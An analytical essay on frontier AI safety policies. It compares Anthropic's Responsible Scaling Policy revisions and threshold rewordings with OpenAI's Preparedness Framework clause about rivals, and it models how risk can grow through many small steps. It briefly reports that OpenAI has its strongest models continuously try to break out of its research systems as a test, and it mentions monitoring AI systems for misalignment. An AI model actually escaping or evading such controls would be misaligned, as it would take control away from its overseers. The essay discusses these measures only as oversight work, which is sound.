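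The argument about rivals is stronger. If only careful developers stop, careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had also expected more help from governments by the time it reached the higher levels. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If ASL-4 or ASL-5 had required such security, keeping the promise could have meant stopping indefinitely. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.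 I think it was right to reject that option, because openly withdrawing a promise is better than appearing to keep it after removing its requirements.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks the company for admitting the change in advance. He still considers it a broken promise that people had relied on, and thinks it will make trust between developers and governments harder to build. For example, a researcher might have joined Anthropic because of the promise, or a legislator might have decided that a law requiring pauses was unnecessary. They can't easily reverse those decisions, even if the new policy is better.

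The critics are particularly convincing about competition. Anthropic needed experience to learn how ambiguous its thresholds would be, but it already had competitors in 2023. It could have said then that its willingness to pause depended on what those competitors did, and people would have known how much to rely on the promise.

The new policy does make its promises depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the AI research threshold. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

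- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match their overall level of protection, and will delay until it does.

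That leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which a competitor is close behind and has not shown that its model is safe. Strong evidence about every competitor will also be hard to get. If there are four competitors and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all four is only 41%.

In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the trust, so the executives can't make them alone. Under the policy, Anthropic may also pause when no rule requires it to, and in November 2026 it delayed training its next model. The delay is good evidence about the company's current leaders, but outsiders can't infer from it what would make Anthropic delay again.

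Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished one goal, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before its January 2027 target. Anthropic archives the old wording of goals it has completed or meaningfully changed, which makes it easier to notice if a goal gets weaker. The goals can motivate staff to build safeguards sooner, but they aren't hard commitments, so missing one doesn't hold back a model.

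### Two thresholds, before and after

Anthropic revised two thresholds between its risk reports of February and August 2026:

| Threshold | Version 3.0, February | Version 3.4, July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI seems to have helped double the pace of progress |
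| New chemical and biological weapons | A model could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | A model could substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 |

Version 3.4 is the newest version of the policy on Anthropic's site, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still cited it as current on 12 November. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that the company's prospectus discusses possible policy updates "to keep humans in control of frontier model development".

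The February wording on AI research could mean either doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic settled on progress, measured against the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. In July, it added a second comparison, with the fastest pace it had sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both.

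The July wording can only make the threshold harder to meet. Suppose Anthropic's models once improved by 15 points a year without AI's help, would now improve by 10 without it, and currently improve by 22 with it. Under the April wording, the pace has more than doubled, because 22 is over twice 10. Under the July wording, it would have to reach 30, which is twice 15.

Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. If AI speeds up research while other sources of progress run out, the overall pace might stay constant. That is a good reason for the change if only pace matters. But AI would account for more than half of the progress in this example, and Anthropic's planned protections for this threshold include monitoring its own AI systems for concerning behaviour. The need for that monitoring depends on how much of the work AI does, even if the company's pace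 hasn't increased.

The July wording took effect a week before the date METR used to judge whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures, so small differences in the definition could have mattered. The public evidence doesn't show whether the April wording would have given a different answer. In November Anthropic decided it had met the stricter July wording, so the change delayed that finding by four months at most.

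The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, according to Zinner. The policy already requires Anthropic to have a risk report reviewed externally if the report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence that this rule will probably apply once the company decides that a particular model has crossed the threshold.

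The weapons threshold now covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, while the old wording covered only far more damaging ones. But a model now meets the threshold only if it can substitute for a rare specialist, whereas before it only had to help significantly. The new wording would therefore not cover a model that makes an expert team much more effective without replacing anyone.

This difference mattered in June, when Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is close to the wording it had removed on 26 May. Mythos 5 would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold, which also required weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic could have settled the question by judging the model under both wordings and publishing both answers. It should do this whenever it changes a threshold. The extra work would be small, and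 if the new wording was a real improvement, the company could explain any difference between the answers.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI has published only two versions of its Preparedness Framework, a beta in December 2023 and a revision in April 2025. The revision reduced the number of risk levels and moved persuasion out of the framework. It also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI's remain more protective than the rival's and overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed.

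OpenAI's clause handles uncertainty about rivals better than Anthropic's. If nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI still has to meet its full requirements, because they apply until it has confirmed that a rival has changed the situation. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because that duty begins only after it has good evidence about its rivals.

However, being more protective than a reckless rival is easy. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective, although eight times as many dangerous requests would get through. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met. It could argue that weaker safeguards add little risk because people who want dangerous help can already get it from the rival.

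### The rewrite OpenAI announced

On 18 August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because Astra had neared the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. When it announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it linked to the version from April 2025. In a blog post on 18 November, OpenAI described its new training gates and safety cases, and said that teams of its strongest models now continuously try to break out of its research systems. These practices are stricter than the old ones, so OpenAI evidently didn't use the rewrite only to relax its rules. But practices described in a blog post are easier to abandon than a published framework, which California's law requires companies to follow.

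OpenAI first told the public which safeguards it required for a Critical model in the announcement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It may have settled the standard internally some weeks earlier. If it had published the standard then, outside experts could have argued that it was too weak before the company had a finished model waiting for approval.

### Ten small steps

Rules can also loosen without anyone editing them, if reviewers judge each new model by comparing it with the last one. Suppose each version of Juniper is 10% riskier than the version before. Reviewers look at the increase, decide that it is small and approve the release. The total risk grows like this:

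risk after n steps = starting risk × 1.1ⁿ

After ten steps that each raise the risk by 10%, the risk is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰). If the developer would never have accepted a doubling, Juniper passed that limit at the eighth step, when the risk reached 2.14 times the original, though that increase looked the same to reviewers as the first. Anthropic went from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 in ten weeks, and at that rate ten steps would take about a year.

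Comparing a model with its predecessor is still useful. The earlier model has a record of real use, which is better evidence than most tests, and a model that differs only slightly from it will probably behave similarly. Risk also doesn't have to rise with capability. If each version's new abilities add 10% to the risk and better safeguards then remove 10% of the result, the risk after ten versions will be about 10% lower than at the start. But reviewers can't tell whether risk has risen or fallen over those versions without looking at the total.

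Small steps are also hard to measure. If Juniper's tests can reliably detect only differences of 25% or more, reviewers could truthfully report "no significant change" ten times in a row.

Anthropic's policy became more exposed to this problem in 2026. In April, it required an extra analysis when the company released a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, so the baseline stayed fixed between reports. Under version 3.4, the baseline includes every model whose risks the company has analysed publicly, including in a system card. Suppose "significantly" means 25%, and each new model is 10% more capable than the last. Under the April rule, the third model would trigger an extra analysis because it would be 33% more capable than the baseline. Under the current rule, a short analysis in each system card would raise the baseline every time, so no model would ever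 reach the 25% threshold. Readers would still have an analysis of each model, but each might show little more than that the model resembles the last.

Anthropic's periodic risk reports are its best protection against gradual increases in risk. In each report, it must assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of competitors' models. In August, Anthropic raised its risk ratings for misalignment and for chemical and biological weapons, which shows that the reports can detect a gradual increase.

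But the ratings are words, so one like "low" might cover both the original risk and 2.6 times that risk. The policy also doesn't specify a rating at which Anthropic must stop. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that when version 3.0 came out, some observers feared risk could rise gradually without any single point setting off an alarm. Regularly assessing total risk partly addresses this fear, but the company would still need a fixed limit to know when to act.

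Comparisons between companies can have the same effect. Suppose two developers take turns releasing the riskiest model in the world, with each model 10% riskier than the one before. Each developer can say that it added little to the existing danger. After ten releases the danger is again 2.6 times as great, though no single decision looked large.

A developer could limit this by comparing every new model with a fixed reference, such as the last model to receive a full assessment. It might allow a total increase of 25% before requiring another full assessment. Juniper would then get one at the third step, however small that step looked. Estimates of the total increase would be rough, but reviewers already rely on rough estimates when they call a single step small.

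Before training starts, the developer should write down which results would change its verdict. Later changes that loosen a threshold would then apply only to models whose training had not yet begun. Sometimes this would hold a model to a rule that everyone now thinks is mistaken. In that case, the developer could ask its board for an exception and publish the reasons, but it would have to admit that it was changing the rule for a model that had failed to meet it.
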